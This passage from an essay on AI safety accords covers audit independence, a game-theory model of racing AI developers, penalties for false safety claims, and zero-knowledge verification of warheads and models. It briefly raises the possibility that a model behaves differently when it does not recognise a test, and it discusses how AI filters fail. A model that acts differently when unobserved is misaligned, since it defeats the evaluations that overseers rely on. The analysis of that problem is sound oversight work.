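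A government laboratory could avoid auditors' dependence on their clients' fees, but it may depend on politicians instead. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who has presented the accord as proof that the industry can police itself has some interest in good results.

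### Would the audits slow the race?

The economist Li Gan asked what the accord would do to the speed of AI development. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

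A company in the model will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers its measure of accumulated danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly loss from waiting for the payoff, 0.25%. This loss is multiplied by *N* because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own research creates. The rest of the formula reflects competition. *κ*, about 7.5%, measures how strongly arriving earlier improves a company's odds, and *π* is the share of the payoff that goes to the winner, one half. The total is about 8.3%. Under a common rule that served the three companies' joint interests, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay.

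Audits change none of these quantities, so Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. The companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 6%. If audits pushed every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%, but the companies would offset part of that reduction by putting more computing power into capability research. One company slowing down alone would achieve about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

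Gan's percentages come from an illustrative scenario and are not meant as forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, so the gap between racing and restraint would be much smaller. The companies in the main model can't choose their own safety effort, and Gan does not measure how well monitoring or board oversight works.

Audits could also show companies what their rivals are doing. The model omits this, because each company picks one research share and keeps to it, so none can respond to evidence about its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies sometimes hold back as long as each can see that the other is doing so. Published audits could help them see this if they covered the pace of development. The accord's audits would be of little use here as they stand, because they cover safety controls and the companies may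 keep the results private.

### Making false claims expensive

A developer that cares only about money will make a false safety claim when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the claim is worth $50 million and has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it. An audit that raises the chance of detection to 50% lowers the necessary penalty to $100 million, so good checks and large fines can partly replace each other.

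| Law | False statements it covers | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | an AI developer's statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk | up to $1 million per violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | deceptive claims to customers | usually an order to stop, sometimes with payments |
| US securities law | important false statements to investors | fines, compensation, and prison for deliberate fraud |
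| EU AI Act | misleading information that makers of general-purpose models give the European Commission | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is the most direct of these. It forbids large developers to make any materially false statement about catastrophic risk or to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It could in principle apply to a company that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it. But even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not deter a false claim worth $50 million unless the state could count many violations or the scandal drove customers away.

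The EU's maximum fine is a stronger deterrent. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is $300 million, enough to deter the same $50 million claim if the chance of detection is above about 17%. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. This part of the Act protects the regulator from being misled but does little about exaggerated advertising.

The Federal Trade Commission expects companies to have evidence before they make a factual claim in an advertisement. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. According to the complaint, one scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but included no fine. The same year, two investment firms paid the Securities and Exchange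 Commission a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

Securities law can also encourage warnings. A company may have to compensate investors if its prospectus leaves out an important risk, but it rarely loses anything by overstating one. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus mentioned possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may be sincere, but a lawyer would have advised including it even if the directors thought the danger remote.

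All these laws work best on precise statements. A regulator can disprove a claim that a model passed 300 tests, but would struggle to disprove "our most aligned model", and American courts often excuse vague praise as ordinary salesmanship. Some claims fall outside the laws. At the launch of a government AI tool, Trump said without giving evidence that it could not "in theory, be hacked into", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

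Harsh penalties can also silence honest developers. Suppose publishing a test result is worth 1 to a company, but there is a 5% chance that the result is wrong and brings a fine of 40. The expected fine is 2, which is more than the result is worth, so the company will publish only what it has to. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Proof without disclosure

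A tester with full access learns secrets, and some owners would rather be doubted than reveal them. Arms-control inspectors face an extreme version of this problem. A country may agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, but it will not let foreign inspectors study their design, and the inspectors can't tell a warhead from a dummy without examining it.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads using the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their test compares each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

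The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector behind it. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count that hides it. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 700, and the inspectors see a total of 1,000. The host sets every detector's starting count so that a real warhead brings the total to about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

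If a dummy lets 450 neutrons through at the same place, the total is 1,150 instead of 1,000. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so the inspectors would notice the difference. The host could cheat by loading 550 for the dummy, but it has to prepare two sets of detectors before the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the dummy and which on the reference warhead. If the host guesses wrong, both pictures come out uneven. It has a one-half chance of guessing right each time, so a cheating host would get through ten rounds about once in a thousand attempts.

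The method shows that two objects match, but not that either would explode or that the country has hidden no other warheads. It fails completely if the reference object is a dummy.

Cryptographers have built similar proofs for AI. A developer can publish a fingerprint of its model and then prove that the model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. But in *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours.

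Such a proof could show that a company had not substituted a safer model for the one it sells, or misreported a score. It could not show that the questions were hard enough, that the developer had not trained the model on them, or that the model would behave the same way when it did not recognise a test. Testing a warhead is simpler because its composition does not change during an inspection. For most AI claims, a trusted person with access to the model and permission to keep some details secret will learn more than a mathematical proof can show.

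### When the truth could invite an attack

Suppose an inspector finds that a missile defence stops only 30% of attacks, but enemies hold back because they believe it stops 80%. In the attack model at the start, publishing the truth would raise the expected loss from 3.5 to 70, but keeping quiet would leave the public paying for a defence that mostly doesn't work.

Confidential checking lets the inspector report a weakness to the people who can repair the system without revealing it to the enemy. But they may not repair it, since a successful bluff removes most of the pressure to do so. A longer version of the example shows how much the repair matters. Suppose there is one would-be attacker each year, enemies have a 10% chance each year of discovering the truth for themselves, and a repair raises the real interception rate to 60%.

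| What happens | Expected loss over ten years |
|---|---|
| The inspector reports in secret, and nobody acts | about 310 |
| The inspector publishes, and a repair takes two years | 156 |
| The inspector reports in secret, and a repair takes three years | about 62 |

Confidential checking is better than publication only if it has at least a 62% chance of leading to the repair. The Homing Overlay plan gives little reason to assume a chance that high, since the officials who knew about the plan never told Congress.

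Supporters of disclosure also argue that citizens have a claim to know what they are relying on, because they pay for the defence and would die if it failed. The bluff may also embolden a president in a crisis or provoke rivals into building more missiles. If fear of retaliation already deters most attackers, as Glaser and Fetter argued, publication does little harm and these reasons are decisive. Supporters of secrecy can reply that citizens would probably rather be safe than informed, at least for a few years, and that nobody can take back a published report.

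At a minimum, the leaders who would rely on the defence in a crisis should know the truth. The case for telling others depends on what they can do with the information. Schools that learned about Evolv's scanners could search bags by hand, so publicity helped them even if it encouraged some students to carry knives. A city can't do much about a weak missile defence. An AI company's weak filter is more like the scanners, because its customers can add their own protections, and because misusers who can try again were never much deterred by the filter's reputation. The inspector can publish how often the filter fails without publishing the prompts that defeat it.

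Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires. An inspector of missile defences could do the same with a longer deadline, but if only bad reports were delayed, an enemy could infer from a delay that the defence was flawed. Congress could avoid that by sealing every report for three years. Voters would then have to wait that long for the findings, and so would a government that wanted to prove to an attacker that its defence worked.
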